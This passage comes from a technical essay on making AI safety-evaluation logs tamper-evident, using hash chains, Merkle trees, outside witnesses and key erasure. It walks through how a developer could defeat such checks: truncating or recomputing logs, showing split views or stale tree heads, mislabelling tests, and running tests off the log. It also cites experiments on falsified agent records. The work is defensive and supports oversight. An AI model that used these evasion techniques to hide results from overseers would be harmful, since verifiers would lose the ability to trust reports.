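If it *drops run 5*, every check still passes. Runs 1 to 4 have consecutive numbers and correct hashes, just as they did before run 5. The start and outcome rule doesn't catch the deletion either, because removing both entries for the last run leaves every remaining start with an outcome.

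A developer can also make the chain consistent again after an edit or a deletion by recomputing the hashes from that point on. After changing run 3 to 98, it replaces the last three hashes with 12, 97 and 05, the correct values for the altered entries. The formula uses no secret, so anyone who holds the whole chain can recompute it from any point. With SHA-256, an ordinary laptop can do this for a log of 10,000 short entries in a fraction of a second.

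Now suppose the verifier had written down the number of entries, five, and the last hash, 85, before the developer made any changes.

| What the developer does | Run numbers | Links between hashes | Count of 5 | Last hash of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits run 3 | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Deletes run 3 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Drops run 5 | pass | pass | fail | fail (37) |
| Edits run 3 and recomputes | pass | pass | pass | fail (05) |
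| Deletes run 3, renumbers and recomputes | pass | pass | fail | fail (86) |
| Replaces run 5 with a new run scoring 95 | pass | pass | pass | fail (59) |

A verifier who relies only on the log misses the last four changes. One who also knows how many runs a timestamped plan promised catches two of those four. Checking the links and comparing the last hash with an outside copy catches all six.

Unlike SHA-256, the toy hash is too weak for real use. Changing run 3 from 118 to 18 leaves its hash at 32, because the hash depends only on the last two digits.

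### Keeping the count and the last hash elsewhere

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that screens plans for editing human genomes and keeps a hash-chained log. The paper explains that truncating such a log leaves no trace in the chain, because the opening part of any valid chain is itself a valid chain. Whoever controls the log can also rewrite it. The software therefore accepts a last hash and an entry count from outside, but users must find someone to hold them.

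Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. That is wrong for a chain with no outside copy of its last hash. Elsewhere, they suggest that organisations could strengthen the log with an external timestamping or transparency service, which would help.

How often the outsider receives a new hash also matters. Zhou (2026) tested shortened logs in *CATP*, which records the permissions that AI coding agents receive. The original log had 600 entries, and an outside party held a checkpoint covering the first 400. Zhou cut the log to 550 entries and, separately, to 350. Both shortened logs passed the software's own check. The checkpoint exposed the cut to 350, because 350 entries can't reproduce a checkpoint for 400, but not the cut to 550. Entries after the latest checkpoint are unprotected, so a missed delivery leaves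 more of the log unprotected.

An evaluation log grows slowly enough that the developer can send the verifier the count and last hash immediately after each start entry, before the harness sends the first question. Once the verifier has that hash, the developer can't remove the run without detection, whatever the result. With weekly checkpoints, the developer could see a bad result on Tuesday and remove the run before Friday's checkpoint.

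The holder must also expect only one chain from the developer. *QCIVET* suggests recording the hash with an RFC 3161 timestamping authority, in Rekor or on a public blockchain, any of which would date it. But a developer could timestamp hashes from two rival chains and later show only the one with the better results, just as it could seal eight plans and open one. A verifier who receives every new hash directly would notice that the second chain doesn't continue the first.

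A hash-chained log doesn't stop a developer from lying in an entry. The developer could let run 3 finish, see a score of 118, and log a crash instead. The plan's retry rule limits how often this is useful, and the verifier can ask for the error messages and the partial transcript. The harness could also log the running score every 20 questions and send the new hash to an outside party each time. A developer who claimed a crash at question 180 would then already have committed to the score up to that question.

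### Erasing keys as the log grows

Another repair works without constant contact with an outsider. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey considered a device, such as an electronic wallet, that an attacker might seize and that only occasionally connects to a trusted computer at a bank. They wanted the entries logged before the seizure to stay trustworthy afterwards.

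The device and the trusted computer share a secret key at the start. For each new entry, the device extends the hash chain and uses the key to compute a *message authentication code*, a short tag that only someone with the key can produce. The device then hashes the key, uses the result as the next key and erases the old one:

A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

An attacker who takes over after entry 5 finds only key 6. Rewriting entry 3 would require keys 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker can't reverse the hash to recover them. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can compute the rest and check every tag.

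The attacker could try dropping entry 5 and passing off the first four entries as the whole log. To guard against this, the device writes a closing entry when the log is finished and then erases the last key. The attacker would need key 5 to add a closing entry after entry 4, but that key no longer exists, and a log without a valid closing entry looks suspicious.

The design also encrypts each entry so that the trusted computer can release the decryption keys for some types of entry and not others. An auditor could check the whole chain while reading only part of it. In a test of weapons knowledge, for example, the auditor might see the settings and scores but not the model's answers.

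Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that nothing protects entries the machine writes after the attacker has taken over, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent it. They added that a machine with a fast, reliable and constant connection should send each entry to the trusted computer. AI developers normally have such a connection, so sending hashes to the verifier is simpler.

A bigger problem is that the developer, unlike an attacker who breaks in later, controls the machine from the first entry and can copy every key before the software erases it. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written." *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging AI agents, accepts the same limit. It also notes that the integrity checks on Amazon's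 cloud logs assume Amazon is trustworthy, and that this kind of assumption fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. A developer that logs its own safety tests is in that position.

Key erasure is still useful against an intruder or a single dishonest employee. It would also prevent a developer from later rewriting entries it had logged honestly, but only if nobody had kept the old keys, which the verifier cannot confirm.

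The computation needed to check a log used to be another objection. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) explains that checking one entry in this type of log means deriving every earlier key in turn, and that later designs that merge many tags into one still process the entries in sequence. This hardly matters for a few hundred evaluation runs, but it matters more if the developer logs every command that an AI agent executes.

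*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a much faster system for recording the requests programs make to a computer's operating system. Its cryptographic core, XLog, keeps one running tag for the log. XLog computes a tag for each new entry with a fresh key, merges it into the running tag, and then erases the key. An intruder would need that erased key to delete the latest entry and remove its contribution from the running tag. XLog also encrypts the tags it stores. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, left its old tags unencrypted, so an intruder could delete recent entries and put back the tag that matched the shorter log.

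In stress tests, Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing loggers, which lost between 31% and 98% of their entries under the same load, while Nitro lost almost none. An overloaded logger can therefore leave a record badly incomplete even if nobody cheats. Nitro's security proof assumes that the logging is honest until an intruder gains full control of the machine, so it doesn't cover a developer, who has full control from the start.

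### A study that logged 52,988 calls

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) is a good example of careful logging. Zhu and Zhang wanted to use an AI model to judge other models' reasoning, and first had to establish whether it gives the same verdict on the same request. They preregistered their thresholds and made 52,988 attempts to call models over the internet. Each attempt is a single request, so one run in the sense used here may contain thousands of attempts.

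Their software wrote one record before each call and another after it. Together, the records contained the full request and its hashes, the unaltered response and its hash, the times, the details the provider returned, and the number of retries. For the main run of the first campaign, the plan listed 3,312 calls, with a hard limit of 3,632. The software counted each call before sending it, so failed calls also counted toward the limit and nobody could retry indefinitely. All 3,312 calls received a response without any retries.

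After an interruption, the software would resume only if the log exactly matched the beginning of the frozen plan, with no calls skipped, repeated or reordered. This prevented researchers from using a network failure to redo calls whose results they disliked. When a run was complete, the software listed the hash of every file in a manifest and locked the directory. A separate tool could later check the files against the manifest.

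The judge failed both main tests. When it scored the same candidate answers twice within one run, the typical correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, against a required 0.90. Of 100 identical requests sent again at least 24 hours later, only 78 produced the same ranking, against a required 99. A verifier therefore can't replace a lost transcript by repeating the run with the same settings, which is a strong reason to log the transcript's hash at the time of the run.

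Zhu and Zhang also published a register of everything they excluded. It includes 1,817 attempts that the provider's server rejected, and a run that they abandoned after 618 attempts because a faulty check had allowed a gap of 10.6 minutes where the plan required two hours. On another day, two copies of the program wrote to the same directory at once, leaving 21 test items with conflicting results. In a hash chain, this mistake could have produced two entries with the same predecessor. Developers who test on many machines at once should have a single logging service that accepts one entry at a time.

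A harness should hash the exact bytes it sends to the provider, because they may not reflect the settings that researchers chose. In one excluded batch, the researchers had set an option to turn off the model's extended reasoning, but the option never reached the provider, and all 100 responses were unusable. The hash in the log was misleading because it correctly recorded the researchers' settings but didn't cover the request that their software sent.

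The researchers are unusually frank in the register, but it depends on their own account. They left three of the abandoned runs unsealed, with no final manifest committing to the contents of their files. A developer should seal abandoned runs as promptly as completed ones, because a verifier will have more questions about them.

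## Publishing the log through Merkle trees and outside witnesses

A hash chain protects old runs as long as somebody outside the developer keeps the latest hash. But a verifier who wants to check a single old run has to recompute every link from that run to the end of the log. The chain also can't stop the developer from giving an auditor and a regulator different latest hashes. Engineers who work on website security faced both problems with far larger logs, and their solutions also work for evaluation records.

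### A tree over eight entries

A *Merkle tree* is a tree of hashes whose single top value, the *root*, fixes every entry below it. The usual rules for building one come from Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, an internet standard for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. A newer version has formally replaced it, but many logs still use its hashing rules:

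leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)

node hash = SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)

The extra byte at the front distinguishes entries from the nodes above them. Without it, a developer could present a log of eight entries as a log of four meaningless ones with the same root, because the two hashes that go into a node could pass for an entry. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, so a log of six entries splits into four and two.

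Suppose a developer has performed four runs and logged a start and an outcome for each, making eight entries. SHA-256 is again too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses two-digit toy hashes. To combine two hashes, we multiply the left one by 7 and the right one by 3, add the products and 1, and keep the last two digits. The first pair, 14 and 52, gives 7 × 14 + 3 × 52 + 1 = 255, so the combined hash is 55.

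| Level | Toy hashes, with the entries that each one covers |
|---|---|
| Entries | 14 (1), 52 (2), 35 (3), 16 (4), 27 (5), 60 (6), 45 (7), 38 (8) |
| Pairs | 55 (1–2), 94 (3–4), 70 (5–6), 30 (7–8) |
| Fours | 68 (1–4), 81 (5–8) |
| Root | 20 (1–8) |

The developer signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement, "8 entries, root 20", is the *tree head*.

Now the verifier wants to know whether entry 6, the outcome of run 3, is in the log. The developer hands over the entry and an *inclusion proof* consisting of three hashes: 27, 30 and 68. The verifier hashes the entry, gets 60, and works up the tree:

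- 7 × 27 + 3 × 60 + 1 = 370, which gives 70
- 7 × 70 + 3 × 30 + 1 = 581, which gives 81
- 7 × 68 + 3 × 81 + 1 = 720, which gives 20

The result matches the root, so entry 6 is in the log. The verifier has not seen any of the other seven entries.

A *consistency proof* shows that a later log extends an earlier one unchanged. After run 3 the log had six entries, and its root was 7 × 68 + 3 × 70 + 1 = 687, which reduces to 87. The verifier kept that tree head. The developer now presents a new tree head along with the hashes 68, 70 and 30. The verifier combines 68 and 70 to get the old root, 87. It then combines 70 and 30 to get 81, and 68 and 81 to get the new root, 20. The verifier used 68 and 70 to compute both roots, so the first six entries have not changed.

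Suppose the developer rewrites the outcome of run 3 in the meantime, changing the hash of entry 6 from 60 to 63. The hash for entries 5 and 6 is then 79, and the new root is 09. If the developer supplies 79 in its proof, the verifier gets 14 for the old root instead of 87. If it supplies 70, the verifier gets the correct old root but 20 for the new one instead of 09. With real hashes, finding a value that works for both roots is infeasible.

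Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of a million entries, an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes. An inclusion proof for one of the 52,988 calls that Zhu and Zhang logged would need 16.

### The first measurements

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presented this kind of log four years before the certificate standard. Unlike Schneier and Kelsey, Crosby and Wallach assumed that the log's keeper is untrustworthy from the start, an assumption that fits the case of a developer logging its own tests.

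They collected four million system messages from 13 of their department's servers and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million. Proving that a randomly chosen message was in the log took about 3 KB, while a hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB. Their proofs were larger than the certificate standard would require, partly because each node also carried data for searching. On one processor core of that period, the software logged 1,750 messages a second and spent 83% of its time on signatures.

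A developer with a few hundred runs doesn't need this efficiency, because a laptop can recheck the whole chain almost instantly. The tree becomes useful when the log covers every call to a model, or when many developers share one log. It also lets outsiders check, without downloading the log, that no earlier entries have been changed or removed.

Efficient proofs help only if someone requests them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a developer who knows nobody will check a particular tree head can tamper freely with the entries that only that head covers. They recommend giving every tree head some chance of being audited, and they assume there is at least one auditor the developer can't corrupt.

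### Two versions of one log

Suppose the developer dislikes the result of run 4. It shows its auditor a log with all four runs and shows the regulator a second log in which a better run replaces run 4. Both logs have properly signed tree heads, and every inclusion and consistency proof within each log succeeds. This is a *split view*, and neither the auditor nor the regulator can discover it alone.

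If the developer shows the auditor and the regulator conflicting versions of the log, they can discover this by comparing tree heads, which engineers call *gossip*. If both versions have eight entries, they will find two signed heads for the same size with different roots. Laurie and colleagues describe such a pair as cryptographic proof of misbehaviour, because only the holder of the log's secret key could have signed both. If the versions differ in size, the auditor and the regulator can demand a consistency proof, which the developer won't be able to produce.

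Gossip is simple in principle, but *Certificate Transparency* left the method to a later document. Gossip requires people to know about each other and to keep exchanging tree heads. A verifier appointed two years after the tests can't take part in an exchange that should have happened during the tests.

A *witness* is an outside party that does this work continuously. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes how witnesses work for a public directory of encryption keys. The log's operator sends the witness a new tree head, along with a consistency proof from the last head it signed. The witness checks the proof, adds its own signature, and stores the new head. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it. Each witness needs to store only one head per log and never needs to see an entry, so a developer can use witnesses without showing them anything confidential.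 In Valsorda's system, collecting the signatures takes less than a second.

A witness doesn't check whether the entries are true. It also follows each log separately, so a developer could run two logs under two names, have both witnessed, and show only the better one. This is the same trick as sealing many plans and opening one, and it has the same remedy. A registry should list exactly one evaluation log for each developer.

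A developer could also hide a run by presenting an old tree head. If run 9 went badly on Tuesday, the developer could show the verifier Monday's tree head, which has all the required signatures. Valsorda left this gap in the first version of his software. He recommends checking the time on the witnesses' signatures, and his log obtains new ones at least once a day even if it has no new entries. A verifier can then reject any head whose signatures are more than about a day old.

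### How many honest witnesses are enough

Suppose there are N witnesses, and readers require signatures from k of them. An honest witness signs only one version of the log, while a dishonest one signs both. If d witnesses are dishonest, the developer can collect at most (N − d) + 2d = N + d signatures across the two versions, and it needs 2k. A split view therefore becomes possible when

d ≥ 2k − N

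| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 of 15 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 of 15 | 9 | 3 |

The first row is the policy Valsorda uses, and one of his three witnesses belongs to his own organisation. That may be fine for a directory of encryption keys, but an AI developer should not count itself as a witness to its own safety tests.

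A simple majority of witness signatures gives little protection. On the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds such logs, Dahlberg (2025) suggested requiring 8 of 15 signatures. Niels Möller replied that a dishonest log could then show two versions with only one compromised witness. That witness would sign both versions, and a different seven honest witnesses would sign each. He still considered the policy a reasonable start. All 15 witnesses were devices of the same type, and an attacker who compromised one through a software update could probably compromise all of them.

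A log needs four witnesses and three signatures to withstand one dishonest witness and still work when one is offline. It needs seven witnesses and five signatures to withstand two dishonest witnesses and still work when two are offline. If readers require every witness to sign, one honest witness is enough, but any witness can then delay the log. An evaluation log could probably tolerate the delay, since a test can usually wait an hour.

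Different readers may also use different policies. Valsorda gives the example of ordinary users who accept signatures from 3 of 10 witnesses. The developer could then show two versions, each signed by a separate group of honest witnesses. He proposes that whoever inspects the full log periodically obtain at least 8 of the 10 signatures. Since 3 + 8 is more than 10, at least one witness must have signed both what the users saw and what the inspector saw. This check relies on that witness being honest, so an inspector who wants a safety margin should ask for 9 or 10 signatures.

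### The witnesses available today

A developer could have its log witnessed for free, but not yet as reliably as a legal duty would require. The Witness Network, a volunteer project, keeps an open list of logs, and participating witnesses add new logs from it automatically. Valsorda added a log to its testing list by submitting three lines of text.

In April 2026, Google offered witnesses for development and staging only, on a best-effort basis, and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that in late November 2026 the company's testing and staging witnesses were running, with support promised until December 2029, but its production witness had no launch date. IPng has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second, so capacity is not the obstacle to launching a production witness.

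Independent witnesses are harder to obtain. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes a working network of dedicated witness devices, called ArmoredWitness, run by a single team at Google. It says the system becomes stronger as more independent organisations run witnesses. Independence matters even more for AI evaluations, because Google also develops AI models and would need other witnesses for its own log. A government AI institute, a university, an audit firm and a rival developer would be better witnesses than four machines belonging to one company.

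Logs can also break by accident, as when a software bug forced IPng Networks to retire one of its certificate logs. A developer whose evaluation log breaks can't quietly repair it, because the repaired version would fail the witnesses' consistency check. The developer should close the log, start a new one whose first entry contains the old log's last tree head, and explain publicly what happened.

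### An experiment with each layer of protection

*Agent Flight Recorder* reports an experiment that adds these protections one at a time. The researchers simulated an AI agent performing 10,000 actions and logged each one. They then tried to edit, delete or reorder entries at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the very end. They also created *forks*, in which the log splits into two different histories from some point on, as in a split view. Each Merkle tree covered a batch of 100 entries. As the outside anchor, the researchers published each batch's root, combined with the previous root, on a blockchain.

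| Protection | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Reordering caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Hash chain and Merkle batches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All of these and an outside anchor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of the configurations raised a false alarm. The hash chain scored 90% because it caught nine of the ten attacks and missed the one on the last entry, which has no successor. The score understates its performance, because the chain would have caught an edit at any of the other 9,999 positions.

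The test slightly overstates how well Merkle batches protect the log. The batches caught the attack on the last entry because 10,000 entries fill exactly 100 batches, so the software had already sealed the final one. With 10,050 entries, the last 50 would have had no sealed root to compare with. Someone in full control of the machine could also rebuild the tree after an edit, just as they could recompute a chain. The researchers acknowledge that detecting the removal of the latest entries after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

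Zhang (2026) acknowledges the same limit in *Right to History*. Zhang's software logs what AI agents do on a personal computer, using the certificate standard's tree. In a log of 10,000 entries, each inclusion proof takes 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. The software protects the log from the agents but not from the computer's administrator, and an AI developer administers its own machines.

The protection requires little time, storage or money. The full system in *Agent Flight Recorder* took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The time rose to about 30 milliseconds when the system sealed a batch and signed the root. Anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the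 computation on a test network and assumed the prices, so the dollar figures are only a guide. At the low-cost network's rate, a single anchor costs about a quarter of a cent, so a developer could anchor the start of each of 500 runs separately for little more than a dollar.

The paper also compares ways of anchoring a log. This part is analysis, not measurement.

| Method | Whom or what the verifier must trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand | Does the evidence survive if the operator fails? |
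|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | the log's operator | nothing | no |
| Signed summaries | the holder of the signing key | whose key counts | if the operator had already delivered them |
| Public Merkle-tree log | the operator of that log | which log to use | if others hold copies |
| Timestamping authority | the authority | which authority to use | if others hold copies |
| Public blockchain | the continued running of the blockchain | nothing | the published root does |

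*Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a blockchain when two organisations are in a dispute and did not choose a neutral party beforehand. It says a public log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler if they chose an auditor in advance. A developer and its verifier can normally agree on an auditor before testing begins, so a witnessed log should suit them well. The table also understates the case for public logs a little, because independent witnesses remove much of the need to trust the operator.

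Even with a blockchain, the developer and verifier have to agree in advance which account belongs to the developer's log. Otherwise the developer could anchor two histories from two accounts and later point to the one it prefers.

The 100% figures apply only to entries that reached the log, and the researchers state explicitly that completeness is not one of their goals.

### Publishing without giving away secrets

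A tree of hashes hides most of what is in the log, but the entries in an evaluation log are easy to guess. The developer should therefore add a fresh random salt to each entry before hashing it.

To open one entry, the developer gives the verifier the entry, its salt and an inclusion proof. *Agent Flight Recorder* manages thousands of such secrets by deriving a key for each batch from one master secret, and a key for each entry from the batch key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and can't work out the others. An auditor who obtains a batch key, perhaps through a court order, can read every entry in that batch.

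Valsorda warns that the developer should save the original entry before publishing the hash. If the original gets lost, outsiders can't tell the accident from a refusal to reveal something embarrassing.

Selective opening gives the developer another way to withhold runs. If it opens five runs of a weapons test, the verifier needs a way to check that there was no sixth. Crosby and Wallach address this with labels. Each entry carries a label, such as "weapons test", and each node in the tree carries the label if anything below it does. The labels are part of what the developer hashes, so it can't change them later. When the verifier asks for all the weapons tests, the developer opens every branch with that label and supplies only the hashes and labels of the other branches. The verifier checks that none of those branches has the "weapons test" label.

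The nodes can also carry numbers. In one of their examples, each node records the largest bank transaction below it. An evaluation log could record the highest score in the same way. If the top of the tree shows a maximum of 48%, the verifier knows without opening any runs that no logged run reached the 50% threshold. However, the developer writes the labels and the scores. A weapons test labelled as a spelling test would be missing from the list, so the verifier should open some of the other entries at random. Ready-made software for this kind of search is also immature. Valsorda wrote that his colleagues expected to have a design called Verifiable Indexes ready by the end of 2026.

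Even when the contents of entries are hidden, the log reveals how many there are and when they appeared. Each tree head includes the log's size, so competitors could see a developer's testing increase sharply before a launch. If the log also covered the work of AI agents inside the company, its growth would reveal how much work they do, and changes in its growth rate at night and on weekends would suggest how closely people supervise that work.

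Publishing at fixed intervals prevents the timing of commitments from revealing activity in the log. For example, the developer could publish a commitment to the state of its log every minute, whether or not anything has happened. For a log of rapid agent actions, the interval could be as short as 50 milliseconds. Each commitment is a salted hash of the current tree head, so outsiders learn neither the size of the log nor whether it has changed. Regular publication also exposes delay, because a developer that wanted to see a result before committing to it would have to miss a slot, which outsiders would notice.

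This conflicts with how witnesses work, because they need the log's size and a consistency proof. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle show that the hidden log has only grown. A simpler way is to make the log grow at a constant rate. The developer adds exactly one entry a minute, either real or a salted dummy, and outsiders can't tell which. Valsorda registered his log with the witnesses for 1,440 requests a day, or one a minute.

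The log would then gain 525,600 entries a year, and an inclusion proof would still need only 20 hashes. The harness would have to wait for the next free minute to log the start of a run before sending the first question. The developer would also have to open every dummy to the verifier, since it could otherwise pass off an unwelcome run as a dummy. This would be easy, because a year's worth of 32-byte salts takes up only about 17 MB. The public could no longer count the runs itself and would have to rely on the verifier's count.

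### Keeping the log checkable for ten years

A regulator may want to re-examine a safety test long after the model's release, perhaps because of an accident. By then someone may have broken the signature scheme that the developer, the witnesses and the timestamping authority used. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in common use today.

Suppose this happens in 2033 to a log from 2027. The tree depends only on hashes, and no known quantum attack makes it practical to find a different entry with the same SHA-256 hash. A verifier who saved the root in 2027, or finds it in a newspaper from that year, can still check the entries against it and detect any change. Salted commitments also still hide their contents.

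The verifier can no longer trust old signatures that first appear after the break. A tree head dated 2027 that nobody saw before 2033 might be a forgery, even if it has seven witness signatures. If a genuine tree head proves that a bad run once existed, the developer can also claim that it is a forgery. For the same reason, two conflicting tree heads would no longer prove misbehaviour.

An outside service can prevent this by renewing the timestamps while the old scheme is still secure. It timestamps the tree head and all its signatures together, using a newer scheme. The new timestamp shows that the old signatures existed before anyone could forge them. Someone has to repeat this whenever a scheme begins to look weak. If the hash function is the weak part, a new timestamp on the old root is not enough. The developer has to build a new tree from the original entries with a stronger hash, and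 the service has to timestamp that tree.

*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) examines three ways to move audit logs to post-quantum signatures, which should resist quantum computers. The operator can sign new entries with both an old and a new scheme, re-sign old entries in a trusted environment, or anchor a Merkle root of the old entries. For an evaluation log, a developer's new signature on its own old entries is weak evidence, because the developer could have changed the entries before re-signing them. Anchoring is better if outsiders check the new root against the tree heads they already hold and sign it. One root can cover every tree head from the past ten years.

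Public log operators have begun to prepare for quantum attacks. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, the specification for witnesses' signatures, recommends the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA for new systems, and both of IPng's working witnesses have ML-DSA keys. In *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, Hayden-IO proposes that Rekor, a public log of software signatures, sign its tree heads with both an older scheme and ML-DSA. Forged software signatures would then still have to appear in a trustworthy log, where people could notice them.

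A post-quantum scheme could fail too. ML-DSA relies on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve, and somebody may find a fast way to solve them. A ten-year record is therefore safer with signatures from two unrelated schemes than with ML-DSA alone, because a forger would have to break both. A good partner for ML-DSA is SLH-DSA, a standard scheme whose security rests on hash functions, which the log already depends on. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older scheme, but this hardly matters for a log that publishes a few tree heads a day.

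Ordinary loss of data is probably a bigger danger than quantum computers. A root is useless without the entries, salts and transcripts behind it, and the developer may benefit from losing them. The verifier should hold an encrypted copy from the start, with the decryption key split between the developer and an independent custodian, or at least test every year that the developer can still open a few old entries. The verifier should also save the witnesses' signatures and public keys, since IPng promises support for its witnesses only until 2029 and changes their keys every year.

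## Why an intact log can still be missing runs

None of the procedures described so far can reliably reveal an unlogged run. But the public logs of website certificates are nearly complete, which raises the question of why, and whether AI developers could achieve the same.

### One log, two histories

Suppose a developer claims that every run of a danger test on its model in March scored below 50%, and its log shows eleven runs, all below 50%. The developer may have performed only those eleven, or it may also have performed a twelfth on a spare server, which scored 58% and was never logged. The log entries, hashes, tree head and witnesses' signatures would be identical in both cases.

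A verifier who reads only these records has to reach the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable". In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues turn this into a short proof about *sound* rules, meaning rules for reaching a verdict that are never wrong when they return "supported" or "contradicted":

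1. If the same records fit one history in which the claim is true and another in which it is false, a sound rule must return "undecidable".
2. Suppose that any history could gain one more violating run without changing the independent records that the verifier reads. If the claim is already false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, add a violating run that the developer leaves out. The claim is now false and the records are the same, so step 1 applies. A sound rule therefore never returns "supported".
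3. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the developer's entries don't help, because the omitted run changes none of those entries.

Step 3 also applies to the witnesses from the previous section. They are outside the developer's control, but they see only the tree heads the developer sends them. The same reasoning holds for the claim that the log contains every run, since any unlogged run, good or bad, would make that claim false.

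The proof assumes that the developer may omit runs but never invents them, that independent parties accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the developer can't alter or forge their records. Real developers could invent runs, but that would only make support harder to establish, because more histories would fit a given log. The most important assumption, made in step 2, is that a bad run could happen without leaving a trace in any independent record. If every run had to pass through a gateway that someone else operated and logged, this assumption would fail and the proof would no longer apply. Zhao and colleagues claim only that support is impossible without some independent evidence, not that any such gateway would be enough.

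Disproving a claim is much easier. One authentic log entry with a score of 58% refutes the claim that every run stayed below 50%, no matter how many other runs are missing.

Even an independent record may not show whether a log is complete. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, an AI agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments sent outside a firm. The firm's mail gateway recorded four. The fourth came from the agent's account, but a person could have used that account too, so the auditor can't tell whether the email belonged in the agent's log.

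Even without certainty, a verifier can sometimes find good statistical evidence that runs are missing. Suppose the verifier tests the released model many times and 30% of the runs cross the threshold. Eleven logged runs of the same model in the same configuration would then all stay below it only about 2% of the time (0.7¹¹), so a log showing that result would be a reason for suspicion. This works only if the verifier can test the same model, and it wouldn't expose hidden runs of a variant that the developer never released.

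Designers of logging software often acknowledge this limit. *AuditWeave* (2026), a tamper-evident log for AI-assisted work, assumes that events "are recorded honestly at capture time", which is what a verifier of safety tests needs to establish. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents involving AI agents, puts recorders that the agents can't control at five points, including calls to models and tools. Each recorder numbers what passes through it, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. *HANSARD* acknowledges that anything that takes another route gets no number.

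### An experiment with 28 false records

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on aider, a program that lets a language model edit code. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's record, then made aider falsify the record as it wrote it. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

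A separate process had meanwhile logged everything sent between aider and the model, along with the programs that started and the files that changed. The researchers compared this outside log with aider's record to find omissions, which appeared only in the outside log, and fabrications, which appeared only in aider's record. They found all 14 of each.

The hash chain was bound to fail, because a chain computed over a false record is just as valid as one computed over a true record. Its score of 0 out of 28 therefore illustrates the proof more than it tests it. The outside log's perfect score is more informative, although the researchers knew in advance which records were false. In a harder test, they fixed the rules for the comparison before performing 84 new runs with another company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

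Records can also lose content when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks again, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar problem, the records of 19 of its 28 runs in the harder test lacked calls that the model had made. Dai and colleagues noticed the missing calls only because they had the outside log.

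Careful reading did not reliably distinguish records with a missing reply from honest ones. Two AI models judged whether aider's records were faithful accounts of the runs. One called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but said the same of 5 of 13 honest ones. The other objected to 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones.

The experiment only partly matches the problem of unlogged runs. Aider left out a reply within a run, but the rest of the run was still recorded. The outside log also covered only the researchers' own sandbox, a closed environment. For the 84 later runs, all network traffic in the sandbox had to go through the logging software. The log would not have included a run elsewhere.

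Dai and colleagues also assumed that whoever operates the sandbox is honest. They checked whether the outside log had been rewritten by comparing it with the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in those 84 runs, and every copy matched. A developer that tests its own model writes the harness, operates the sandbox and provides the model, so it would control all of these records.

### How certificate logs became nearly complete

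When someone visits a website, the browser checks the site's *certificate*, a file that links the site to a cryptographic key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these files. A browser that trusts an authority accepts any valid certificate from it, so an attacker with a false certificate can impersonate the site.

In July 2011 an intruder issued false certificates through DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked 333 certificates by the end of the month and believed it had contained the breach. It had missed a certificate for google.com, issued on 10 July, which an attacker used for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The certificate was discovered in late August, after a user in Iran saw a warning in Chrome.

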